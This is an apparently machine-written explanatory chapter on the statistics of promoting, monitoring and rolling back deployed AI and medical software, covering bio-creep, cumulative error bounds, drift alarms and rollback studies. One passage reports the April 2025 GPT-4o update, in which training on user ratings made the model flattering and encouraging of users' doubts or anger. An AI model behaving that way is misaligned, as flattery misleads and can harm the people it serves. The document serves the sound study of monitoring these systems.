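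The study by Qin and colleagues is useful mainly for showing that an upgrade can damage the means of reversing it. They describe a grasping skill that succeeds more often but skips an alignment check on which the recovery procedure depends. Each movement is within the permitted limits, and the problem appears only when the system tries to recover. The failure rate of one in five in simulation doesn't predict how often a support agent's rollback would fail, since returning to an old prompt is easier than recovering a robot arm mid-movement.

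Their full system therefore checks before activation whether recovery would still work. They estimate that the success rate would fall to 58.3% without this check and to 52.1% without monitoring after activation. They calculated both figures from the full system's logs instead of running the weaker versions. An operator can make the same kind of check by rolling the candidate back once in a test copy before any customer sees it.

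### Two failures in use

OpenAI released its April 2025 GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts, because the offline tests and the live comparison looked good. The company later said that one of the changes had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. It suspected that this had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The live comparison had a similar weakness, because people often like replies that agree with them. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have revealed the problem. The testers' unease was better evidence, and OpenAI later said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

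OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the harm without replacing the model. It began the full rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. This restored the earlier model but couldn't undo conversations in which the update had already encouraged someone's doubts or anger.

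Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in the spring of 2026 were harder to trace because they came from three changes made weeks apart. If Anthropic had responded to complaints at the end of March by reversing only the latest change, it would have removed the bug that cleared old reasoning but left the lower reasoning effort in place.

Comparing each new version only with the one before it could have missed part of this decline. If Anthropic had kept a small random group of users on the February configuration, it would have had a simultaneous control for all three changes. But those users would have waited longer for real improvements, and engineers would have had to maintain an old version for months.

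## Small losses that add up over many promotions

A system can pass its test at every promotion and still end up worse than it began. This happens when each test allows a small loss against the version being replaced and nobody adds up the losses.

Suppose the shop lets each candidate follow the refund policy up to 1 percentage point less often than the current version, and the first version follows it in 97% of replies. If each of ten promotions lowers compliance by the full point, it falls to 87%. Every one of these promotions is within the shop's rule, so a smaller error budget wouldn't prevent the decline.

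A slower decline is more likely. The candidate in the sealed test lost 0.4 points of compliance. A candidate whose true loss is that size passes a 2,000-task test about 60% of the time. Ten such promotions would lower compliance to 93%. At 2,000 conversations a day, the number that break the policy would rise from about 60 to 140.

These losses don't have to cancel out over time. An agent that gives refunds too freely may also solve more customers' problems, so candidates that do better on the main measure may tend to do worse on refunds.

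### A fixed reference and its limits

The shop can prevent the decline by comparing every candidate's compliance with that of one fixed version, such as the one it used in January. After two promotions that each lowered compliance by 0.4 points, a third candidate with the same loss would be 1.2 points below the January version. That is outside the 1-point margin, and such a candidate would pass only about 1% of the time on 2,000 tasks. As long as the statistical bounds hold, every promoted version stays within 1 point of the January version, however many promotions there are.

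The margin can run out, though. Once the current version is 0.8 points below the reference, a candidate that doesn't affect refunds has only about a 16% chance of passing. The engineers would have to raise compliance again before they could easily promote anything else.

A fixed reference also doesn't protect later improvements. If the shop later raises compliance to 99%, a candidate at 96% is still within 1 point of the January version, even though promoting it would lower compliance by 3 points. The old version may also stop working when a supplier withdraws the model or changes a tool. Eventually the shop has to choose a new reference, but if it does so after every promotion, it is back to comparing each candidate with the latest version.

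### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one that passed. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether it would also happen with diagnostic software. They expected the risk to be greater than with drugs, because manufacturers can change software quickly and cheaply.

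They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A change was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than 5 points. They required an improvement partly because manufacturers have sometimes changed products only to extend patents or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products against the changed ones.

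This definition allows performance to decline even when every update brings a real improvement in one measure. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both sensitivity and specificity by 1.25 points.

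Feng and colleagues compared six policies. Three are simple: approve everything, never approve a change, or test each change at the 5% level against the original version. A fourth runs the same test against the latest approved version. The other two also control the error rate over a series of changes:

- BAC (bad approval count) tests each candidate against every version approved so far. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of about 15 periods.
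- BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) uses similar tests but allows more errors when the software is improving. Each time a version proves better than the last benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark and the allowance grows. With four new benchmarks in a window, the policy tolerates about one bad approval.

BABR counts benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

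BAC can test a candidate against many earlier versions without dividing the error level among the tests. It compares the candidate with each version in turn, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad candidate only if the candidate passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the level of one test.

The researchers simulated each of several situations 50 times. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity, either at the end or over the whole run.

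| Policy | Proposals slightly worse each time, at end | Proposals rise and fall, at end | More training data, whole run | Large improvements, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.2% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| Test against latest | 71.7% | 80.1% | 86.0% | 77.1% |
| Test against original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 78.0% | 79.9% | 84.2% | 75.3% |
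| BABR | 78.0% | 79.9% | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Never change | 78.8% | 69.7% | 63.1% | 68.2% |

In the first situation, the manufacturer kept proposing the kind of trade described above for 200 periods. Testing against the latest version approved about nine changes per run, and both measures fell by about 7 points, more than the 5 points allowed for any single change. Feng and colleagues report that this decline was consistent. BAC and BABR approved about one change per run and made no bad approvals.

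Testing against the original failed in the second situation, where proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately got worse and better. Once the software was well above its starting level, even versions much worse than the current one could pass. Testing against the original approved about 42 changes per run and finished 5 points below BAC and BABR. Testing against the latest version did slightly better than BAC and BABR, so an operator who saw only this situation might wrongly conclude that testing against the latest version was safe.

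The controlled policies missed some beneficial changes. When the manufacturer kept retraining on more data, testing against the latest version approved an average of 3.5 changes, compared with 2.2 for BAC and 2.5 for BABR. With large improvements, testing against the latest version approved 3.4, and BAC and BABR approved about 3 each. In both situations, accuracy over the whole run was up to 2 points lower under the controlled policies. Most of this loss came from delay, since the table of results shows nearly the same final accuracy under all three policies. A 4-point gap between final versions in the last situation appears in the paper's text but not in the table.

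Even the controlled policies allow errors to accumulate over a long enough time. BAC's limit applies to each window, so over 200 periods it would permit about 2.5 bad approvals. Extending the window to the software's whole life would make beneficial changes much harder to approve.

### Adding up the permitted losses

Under Lonkar's adoption rule, a new reference must first pass a bridge test against the old one. The test uses fresh tasks and has its own share of the error budget. The new reference passes if the lower bound on its difference from the old one is no worse than a tolerance ρ, which the team sets beforehand.

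Let Q(A) be version A's true score on a protected measure. Suppose the shop has used references R₀, R₁ and R₂ in turn, and A is a version tested against R₂. Then

Q(A) − Q(R₀) = [Q(A) − Q(R₂)] + [Q(R₂) − Q(R₁)] + [Q(R₁) − Q(R₀)]

because Q(R₂) and Q(R₁) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. The first bracket is at least −ε, where ε is the ordinary non-inferiority margin, and the others are at least −ρ₂ and −ρ₁. The same cancellation works for any number of references, so

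total loss ≤ ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

after K replacements. With a 5% error budget covering every candidate test and bridge test, there is at least a 95% chance that all these limits hold at once.

If the shop's margin is 1 point and it replaces the reference three times with a tolerance of half a point, compliance can fall by at most 2.5 points, whether the shop makes ten promotions or a hundred. If it tested each candidate only against the latest version, the limit would grow by 1 point with each promotion, reaching 10 points after ten.

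The shop could set the tolerance to zero so that the limit never grows. A new reference would then need evidence that it is at least as good as the old one. A version that is exactly as good would rarely pass, so the shop would usually have to wait for a real improvement.

The shop can also tighten the limit by using the results of the bridge tests. If a test shows that compliance rose by at least 0.8 points, it can enter a gain of 0.8 in the sum instead of a loss of 0.5. This is valid because all the lower bounds hold at once.

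### Adding up the certified gains

For the main score, REUSE keeps a running certificate C, which starts at zero. At each promotion, the operator adds the lower bound ℓ on the candidate's gain. If ℓ is negative, the operator adds nothing, because the promotion test has already shown that the candidate is better. With V(A) as version A's true average score, the total gain after t rounds is the sum of the gains at each promotion:

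V(Aₜ) − V(A₀) = sum of true gains ≥ sum of max(ℓ, 0) = C

REUSE's 95% guarantee also covers the certificate, so C has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding the true total. Sun and colleagues hide the certificate from whoever proposes changes, because its value would reveal more than the permitted verdicts do.

The certificate can be far below the true gain. If the support agent's candidate wins 60 of 1,000 tasks and loses 30 in the first round, it passes, but the certificate rises by less than 0.1 points. With 5,000 tasks and the same win and loss rates, the certificate would rise by about 1.5 points. The true gain is 3 points in both cases.

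Each promotion subtracts another allowance for chance, so the gap grows. Sun and colleagues therefore also describe a direct comparison between the current version and the original, which subtracts only one allowance. Suppose five promotions in the first five rounds each gain 3 points and raise the support agent from 80% to 95%. By the normal approximation with 5,000 tasks, the running certificate would be about 7.8 points. If the first and last versions disagree on 21% of tasks, the direct comparison would certify about 12.6 points. The direct comparison needs its own error budget, set here at another 5%.

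A certificate can rise while other measures get worse. The support agent could solve more problems with every promotion while following the refund policy less often, and REUSE would certify only the gains. Sun and colleagues leave secondary measures such as safety and cost to future work, so for now the shop would also need something like Lonkar's sum.

Both sums require the same measure and the same population of tasks, because otherwise the middle terms don't cancel. Suppose the first promotion raises the share of solved tasks from 80% to 83%. The shop then launches a new product, and the same version solves 78% of the new mix of questions. A second promotion raises that to 81%. The two gains add up to 6 points, but if the original version would solve 79% of the new mix, the real improvement is only 2 points. Switching to a stricter judge between the two tests could cause the same mistake.

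### Changes authorised in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get future updates authorised before they build them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the latest version of its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each.

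The previous edition of this FDA guidance (2024) divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. In slides on a related draft for all medical devices, FDA also asks for predefined acceptance criteria for each change. Some changes still need a new application, and the latest version of the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

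These plans address part of the statistical problem. Once a manufacturer commits to a test and a pass mark, it can't switch to more convenient ones after seeing the results, and FDA can object to a weak test before anyone uses it. But the guidance is not binding, and the manufacturer proposes the criteria and still has to choose what to compare each update with, how much loss to allow, how often to reuse test data, and how to divide the error budget among updates.

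The choice of comparison matters for software such as ContaCT, which alerts a specialist when a brain scan seems to show a blocked large vessel. Feng and colleagues give its sensitivity as 87%. Suppose its manufacturer retrained it on more scans and allowed each update to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before. Five updates could then lower sensitivity to 77%. A fixed minimum of 85% would prevent that, but if later versions reached 95%, sensitivity could still fall by 10 points. Testing each update against every earlier version, as BAC does, would protect both the original level and the later gains.

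Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices don't yet use these plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, which covers research from 2023 to 2025. For those that do, Feng and colleagues suggest limiting errors over a long period by using an automatic approval policy for routine updates and having human experts do a comprehensive review every couple of years.

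## When drift makes the evidence expire

Every guarantee so far applies to one population of tasks. If the shop certifies that the promoted version of its support agent solves more problems than the version it replaced, the certificate covers the messages and correct answers from the period when the shop drew its test tasks. Later, customers ask about other things and the shop changes its policies. Testing on more tasks from the original period would only make the estimate for that period more precise.

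### How much change a certified gain can absorb

Suppose the shop has certified a gain of at least 1.5 points, as it could with about 5,000 tasks. Let D(w) be the difference between the two versions' scores on task w: 1 if only the promoted version solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. If P(w) was the probability of that task during the test and Q(w) is its probability now, then

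change in gain = Σ D(w) × [Q(w) − P(w)]

Some tasks have become rarer and others more common. The probability that the rarer tasks lost equals the probability that the others gained, and statisticians call this amount the total variation distance, d. In the worst case, only the promoted version solves the tasks that became rarer, and only the old version solves those that replaced them. Each replacement then moves D from 1 to −1, so

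size of the change in gain ≤ 2d

A certified gain of 1.5 points, or 0.015, is therefore secure only up to a distance of 0.0075. If there are 2,000 conversations a day, 15 of the worst kind would be enough to eliminate the gain.

The shop can't directly check whether d is still below 0.0075, because almost every message is unique. Two samples from the same week would share hardly any text, so they would seem completely different even if nothing had changed.

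Real shifts usually do less damage than the worst case. Suppose a new product accounts for 10% of messages, and the promoted version does 1 point worse than the old one on those messages but still 3 points better on the rest. Its overall gain is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 points, a fall of 0.4 points, whereas the worst-case formula allows a fall of 20.

A smaller shift can do far more damage. The promoted version alone solved 6% of the sealed tasks, and the old version alone solved 3%. Suppose that two-thirds of the tasks only the promoted version solved depended on a rule about refunds on separate parcels, and the shop then reverses that rule. On those tasks, 4% of the total, the old version is now right and the promoted one wrong. The gain of 3 points becomes a loss of 5, although customers are sending the same messages as before. The shop can't distinguish these cases by the amount of change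 alone, so it has to measure how the change affects results.

### What a confidence sequence estimates under drift

A confidence sequence that allows for drift still estimates the average gain over past tasks. Suppose the promoted version is 3 points better than the old one over the first 1,000 tasks and 1 point worse from then on. After 2,000 tasks, its average gain is still 1 point, and the average doesn't reach zero until the promoted version has been worse for 3,000 tasks. Even a perfect estimate of the average would be positive until then.

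The betting sequence from the earlier sections can't reliably estimate even this average. Its bet against a possible improvement m is fair only if the expected gain is m on every task, and under drift the expected gain varies between tasks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses one of Howard and colleagues' empirical Bernstein sequences when conditions may change, because it allows the expected value to vary from one observation to the next.

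The simpler bet against a gain of zero remains valid in a limited sense. If the candidate was never better on average during the test, the bet's wealth still has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. But reaching 20 is evidence only that the candidate was better at some point, which may have been three weeks ago.

The shop could discard old results and use only last week's. The estimate would be more current but noisier, and it still wouldn't cover next week. No amount of past data can do that without an assumption about how quickly conditions change.

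### Three kinds of expiry

A promoted version whose evidence has expired may still be the better one, but the operator no longer has good grounds for believing so. An operator can base expiry on the calendar, monitoring results, or the range of uses the test covered.

| Expiry | What the operator needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | An assumed limit on the speed of drift | A sudden change before the date |
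| When monitoring raises an alarm | Recent outcomes that somebody has checked | Harm done before the alarm |
| When the declared domain changes | A written description of the intended use | Gradual change that nobody announces |

To set a date, the operator has to assume a maximum rate of drift. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) makes a similar assumption for medical software, limiting how much any version's average loss can change between periods. If each version's failure rate can change by at most v points a week, the difference between two versions can change by at most 2v points a week. The table shows how long a certified gain of 1.5 points would last. The rates are illustrative, and an operator would have to estimate its own.

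| Assumed limit on each version's weekly change | Largest weekly fall in the gain | Time until the gain could reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 0.1 points | 15 weeks |
| 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 7.5 weeks |
| 0.5 points | 1 point | 1.5 weeks |

A fixed expiry date needs no monitoring and is hard to dispute, but it is reliable only if the assumed rate of drift is accurate. If the shop reverses its refund rule in the second week, an expiry date in the fifteenth week comes too late.

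Some changes are known in advance because the operator makes them. The shop can write down which products, languages, policies and tools its sealed tasks covered. If it later starts serving customers in France, it can check that record and see that the test included no French messages, without waiting for a statistical alarm. It can keep relying on the evidence for English messages while staff handle the French ones.

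These rules work best together, so that the evidence expires as soon as any one of them applies. A law or standard may also set an expiry date, depending on the industry and country, so operators have to check the requirements for their own product. Forbidding changes to a system doesn't keep its old evidence valid. Feng notes that the FDA at the time required approved algorithms to stay locked, although a locked algorithm can get worse as patients and clinical practice change.

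### An alarm for harmful change

A monitor that reacts to every change in the data would sound constantly. Podkopaev and Ramdas want an alarm only when a system's risk, meaning its average loss, has risen by more than a tolerance that the operator chose beforehand. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the tolerance and the largest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the risk under the original conditions, from a labelled sample of fixed size.
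3. As live outcomes arrive, keep updating a lower bound on the current risk, using a confidence sequence.
4. Raise the alarm when the lower bound on the current risk exceeds the upper bound on the original risk plus the tolerance.

The bounds on the original and current risk each get half of the permitted error probability. A false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong, so its probability stays within the limit however often the operator checks.

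The promoted support agent failed on 170 of 1,000 sealed tasks, or 17%. With a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 19.3% on the original failure rate. Adding a tolerance of 5 points gives an alarm threshold of 24.3%. If the true failure rate has already risen to 30% when the shop starts monitoring, the lower bound on the current rate should pass the threshold after about 600 checked conversations.

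If conditions may keep changing, the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which delays the alarm. Suppose the shop has already checked 2,000 conversations at the old failure rate of 17% when the rate jumps to 30%. It would have to check another 2,600 before the average reached 24.3%, and still more before the lower bound did. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average risk since the start, so a long period of low risk can dilute a recent increase there too.

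To avoid this, the shop can start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. Each new test starts without the earlier good results that would dilute the harm. But with endless new tests, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee becomes an average waiting time. As Podkopaev and Ramdas explain, if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. With one test a day and δ at 5%, that guarantees only 20 days. To guarantee an average of two years, the shop would have to set δ to about 0.14%, which would delay real alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats harmful shifts as this kind of change-detection problem and shows that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

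Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that how large a change looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. They trained a network to read clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only shifting the digits, which looks like the mildest distortion to a person, consistently raised the error rate by more than their tolerance of 10 points. In a test on photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog did consistent harm.

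This kind of alarm tracks only one version, so the shop can't use it to judge whether the promotion was a mistake. Suppose customers' questions become harder, and the promoted version's success rate falls from 83% to 76%. The alarm might sound, but if the old version's rate would have fallen from 80% to 70%, the promoted version's lead has doubled from 3 points to 6.

### Telling kinds of drift apart

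Knowing what has changed helps the operator decide how to respond. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adapts to mild changes in a system's inputs, raises an alarm for changes it can't adapt to, and helps identify the cause.

The method starts with a set of earlier cases whose outcomes are known. It gives each case a score for how strange it is, for example the gap between the predicted and actual outcome. A new case's p-value is roughly the share of scores, including its own, that are at least as high. If about ten in a thousand are, the p-value is about 0.01. While conditions stay the same, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a bettor can't make money on average by guessing the next one. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by

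1 − (p − 0.5)

This is 1.49 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.51 for a p-value of 0.99. A long run of strange cases makes the wealth grow. If nothing has changed, the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, by Ville's inequality.

A standard monitor of this kind can also raise an alarm when a change is harmless. Prinster and colleagues use the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, its data change, but the predictions may become easier because young adults have a lower and less variable risk. Their method corrects for this by reweighting the earlier cases to match the new mix of patients. If young adults made up 20% of the earlier patients and 60% of the current ones, each earlier young adult counts 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 times and each other earlier patient 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 times. Like the weights used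 to estimate outcomes in shadow deployment, these can't make up for missing cases. If the new patients are much older than any in the earlier data, there are no similar cases to reweight, and the monitor raises an alarm.

A separate test checks only whether the inputs have changed. If the main monitor raises an alarm but the input test detects no change, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as when a new microbial strain makes sepsis more severe in children. For the shop, this would suggest a changed refund rule rather than a new mix of customers.

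In a correction to their paper, Prinster and colleagues state that earlier versions of their theory left out a key assumption and that the practical and experimental claims are unaffected.

### From alarms to actions

After an alarm, the operator still has to decide what to do. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes Drift2Act, a system that connects monitoring to a fixed list of responses. It obtains correct labels for a random sample of cases from a recent window and calculates an upper bound on the average loss in that window. The bounds from all the checks hold simultaneously with a stated probability.

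While the upper bound stays at or below a threshold, the system keeps running and may make minor corrections, such as adjusting the model's stated confidence. Once the bound rises above the threshold, the system stops answering or hands cases to people, then moves to stronger steps such as rollback or retraining. Waiting periods prevent it from retraining or rolling back too often.

The alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas goes off only when the data show harm, so it can't go off without labels. Drift2Act has a stricter rule that requires evidence that the system is safe, so it needs a steady supply of labels to avoid a handover. If the shop sets the threshold at a 25% failure rate, the true rate is 17%, and it divides a 5% error budget over 100 daily checks, then by Hoeffding's inequality it would need about 590 labels in each window just to have an even chance of being allowed to continue.

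To save labels, Drift2Act monitors signals that don't need any, such as whether the model represents recent inputs differently or its predictions have become less certain. It requests more labels when these signals suggest drift. To help choose a response, it also uses the signals and any labels that have arrived to estimate whether the change affects the inputs, the correct answers or only a subgroup.

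Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no safety violations, fast recovery and moderate cost on two image collections and an artificial data stream. Their method did better than raising alarms alone, adapting constantly or retraining on a schedule. It also did better than a version without the upper bound, which suggests that the unlabelled signals weren't enough on their own.

### When labels arrive late or never

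Most of these methods require labels showing which outputs were right. Suppose the shop counts a problem as solved only if the customer doesn't write back within a week. If a change raises the failure rate from 17% to 30% on a Monday, the first complete results arrive the following Monday. By then the agent will have handled about 14,000 conversations and left roughly 1,800 more customers than usual without a solution.

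Signals that need no labels can reveal some faults sooner. For example, a sudden rise in empty messages or requests for a human is visible the same day. But if only the correct answer has changed, the messages and the agent's replies may look the same as before. The shop should have staff check a few conversations straight away, and check more after it changes a policy.

Missing labels can be worse than late ones, because the missing cases are seldom a random sample. Suppose the shop relies on a survey, and 30% of satisfied customers answer it but only 10% of those whose problem wasn't solved. A true failure rate of 17% would appear as 6.4%, and 30% would appear as 12.5%, so an alarm set at 24.3% would not go off in either case. More answers at the same response rates wouldn't correct the bias. Drift2Act's guarantee depends on sampling cases at random and getting a label for each one, so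 the shop would have to follow up the selected conversations even when the customers ignored the survey.

### Approving new versions while conditions change

Drift also affects the rules for approving later candidates. The policies that Feng and colleagues designed to prevent a slow decline in medical software control their error rates only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. In a separate paper, Feng drops this requirement and allows the drift to depend on earlier approvals, for example because doctors come to trust the software and treat patients differently.

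In each period, the manufacturer proposes a new version, the approval policy assigns a weight to each version proposed so far, and a new batch of labelled cases arrives. The policy can combine the predictions of several versions according to their weights. It can also abstain, which incurs a fixed penalty per case. For the support agent, abstaining would mean handing the conversation to staff.

No single approval rule suits every kind of drift, so the method runs many. Some assume that most new versions are improvements, while others require much more evidence. The rules also differ in how much they rely on past performance to predict future performance. After each batch, the method gives more weight to the rules that would have done well. In simulations and tests on real data, it learned to approve improvements quickly when conditions were stable and to abstain when drops in performance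 were common.

Feng proves that the average loss over the whole period stays below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin, provided that drift stays within the assumed limit. The protection for users therefore depends on the loss assigned to abstaining. If handing a conversation to staff counts as 0.3 of a failure and the margin is 0.05, the guaranteed limit is 0.35, about twice the support agent's present failure rate of 0.17. Because the limit applies to the average, bad periods can still occur if better ones make up for them. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of false promotions.

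### Retrain, alert or roll back

How well staged deployment works under drift is partly an empirical question. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a policy called RAR that chooses between these responses. It moves between five states:

- Serving: the current model answers everything.
- First canary: a retrained model answers 20% of cases.
- Second canary: the retrained model answers all cases, while the old one runs in shadow.
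- Soft hold: after a rollback for poor quality, the system waits before it retrains, unless accuracy falls severely.
- Hard hold: after a rollback for corrupted inputs, the system can't retrain until the inputs are clean again or a time limit passes.

RAR retrains only if a detector reports drift, enough labels have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of drift but one of the other conditions fails, it sends an alert and keeps the current model.

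The researchers ran RAR and six other policies on 13 data streams. Eight were real, on subjects such as electricity, weather and flights. The researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real streams. Each policy gained a point for every correct prediction and lost points for each retraining, alert and rollback. With a retraining penalty of 100, one retraining was as bad as 100 wrong predictions.

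The main hypothesis was that RAR would beat the simpler policies on most streams and at most retraining penalties. The results did not support it. When each retraining was penalized as much as one mistake, RAR did not clearly beat all four of its serious competitors on any stream. Policies that retrained on a schedule, or whenever the detector signaled drift, did best.

RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, there was a range of costs in which it beat scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing.

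| Stream | Retraining costs at which RAR beat all three |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corruption followed by drift | 41 to 1,013 mistakes |
| Forest cover, unaltered | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, with a sudden change added | 237 to 961 |

Policies that retrained often did better when retraining cost less, and leaving the model alone was better at higher costs. Four other streams had no such range of costs, and on the remaining five, whether one existed depended on which cases the canary happened to receive. The four successes come from only two original datasets, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be.

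Sadeghian and colleagues also tested RAR without the canary, and therefore without rollback, which the policy can do only during a canary. When each retraining was counted as equal to one mistake, this change improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams, worsened it on one and made no difference on the other. On the unaltered forest data, the gain was equivalent to about 2.5 points of accuracy. With canaries, the policy had rejected many retrained models that would have been improvements, and the outdated model had still served 80% of cases during each first canary.

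This is evidence against using slow canaries for cheap, frequent updates whose errors are all equally minor. It is much weaker evidence against using them for a support agent that might send a customer's address to a stranger, because the study treated all errors as equally harmful. The researchers had also planned to measure how much harm a canary prevents each time a bad model goes live, but they dropped that test before running it because its definition didn't cover models created near the end of a stream.

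RAR's main difficulty was often time. With the default settings, waiting for labels and completing both canaries took about 6,400 cases. On the unaltered electricity stream, the detector reported a change about every 1,700 cases, so conditions could change several times before RAR finished adapting. The shop could have the same problem. Spending two weeks collecting sealed tasks and 17 days on a canary would take a month for each promotion. If the shop changed its product range every month, the evidence would be out of date almost as soon as it was complete.

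RAR did trigger fewer unnecessary retrainings. On the electricity stream with a sudden change added, it retrained 60 times before the change over 30 runs, compared with 510 times for detector-triggered retraining. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, since the original data also contained real drift. An operator who has to review every new model might accept somewhat lower accuracy to have fewer models to review.

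### Why rollback may be the wrong response

Rollback makes sense when the promoted version has a fault that the old version lacks, but drift affects both versions. The evidence for the old version is also at least as old as the evidence for the promoted one, and usually older.

When harder questions lowered the promoted version's success rate from 83% to 76% and the old version's from 80% to 70%, a rollback would have left another 120 of the shop's 2,000 daily customers without a solution. A rule that automatically rolls back whenever performance falls would make this mistake. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in fields such as credit and healthcare, automated rollback can quietly restore a model whose known faults prompted the retraining.

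The experiments also included a stream with subtle corruption, the kind of fault that rollback is meant to handle. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back after the corruption began, yet it finished well behind the policies that simply retrained. One likely reason is that it trained its new models on fewer labelled cases.

Before rolling back, the shop should find out whether the old version does better under current conditions. If the promoted version is doing serious harm and there's no time for that, handing conversations to staff is safer than restoring an agent that nobody has tested on the new questions. The old version is a reasonable temporary choice when it is known not to have the fault, for example when the fault is a new tool that refunds the wrong amount.

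### Renewing the evidence

The most reliable way to renew expired evidence is to draw a new sealed set from current messages and have staff work out the correct answers under current policies. The shop can then compare the promoted version with the old one again, using a new share of the error budget. If the result is inconclusive, the shop has no current evidence favouring either version and should keep whichever could do less harm while it collects more evidence.

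When only the mix of familiar questions has changed, the shop can reweight its earlier results. Suppose the promoted version was 6 points better on refunds, which made up 40% of the sealed tasks, and 1 point better on everything else. Its overall gain was 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 points. If refunds fall to 10% of messages, the estimated gain becomes 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 points. This calculation takes a few minutes and needs no new labels, but it assumes that the gain within each category hasn't changed. It can't account for a new product or a changed refund rule.

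The shop can also narrow the range of messages the agent handles. If all the doubt concerns a new product, staff can answer questions about it while the agent continues with the rest. The shop must be able to recognise the excluded messages before the agent answers. It should exclude messages because conditions changed for them, not because the agent got them wrong in the latest test. Some messages about the new product will still reach the agent because customers don't name it, so the shop should check how often this happens.

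Finally, the shop can keep the old version running after the promotion. Running it in shadow gives good evidence only about first replies, so a small share of live traffic is needed to measure complete outcomes. With 5% of conversations, the old version would handle 3,000 in 30 days, enough to estimate the difference between the versions to within about 1.4 points either way if the shop looks once at the end. If the promoted version is still 3 points better, the comparison leaves about three extra customers a day without a solution. Its purpose is to check whether the promotion is still justified, so the shop can end it once it would no longer go back to the old version.
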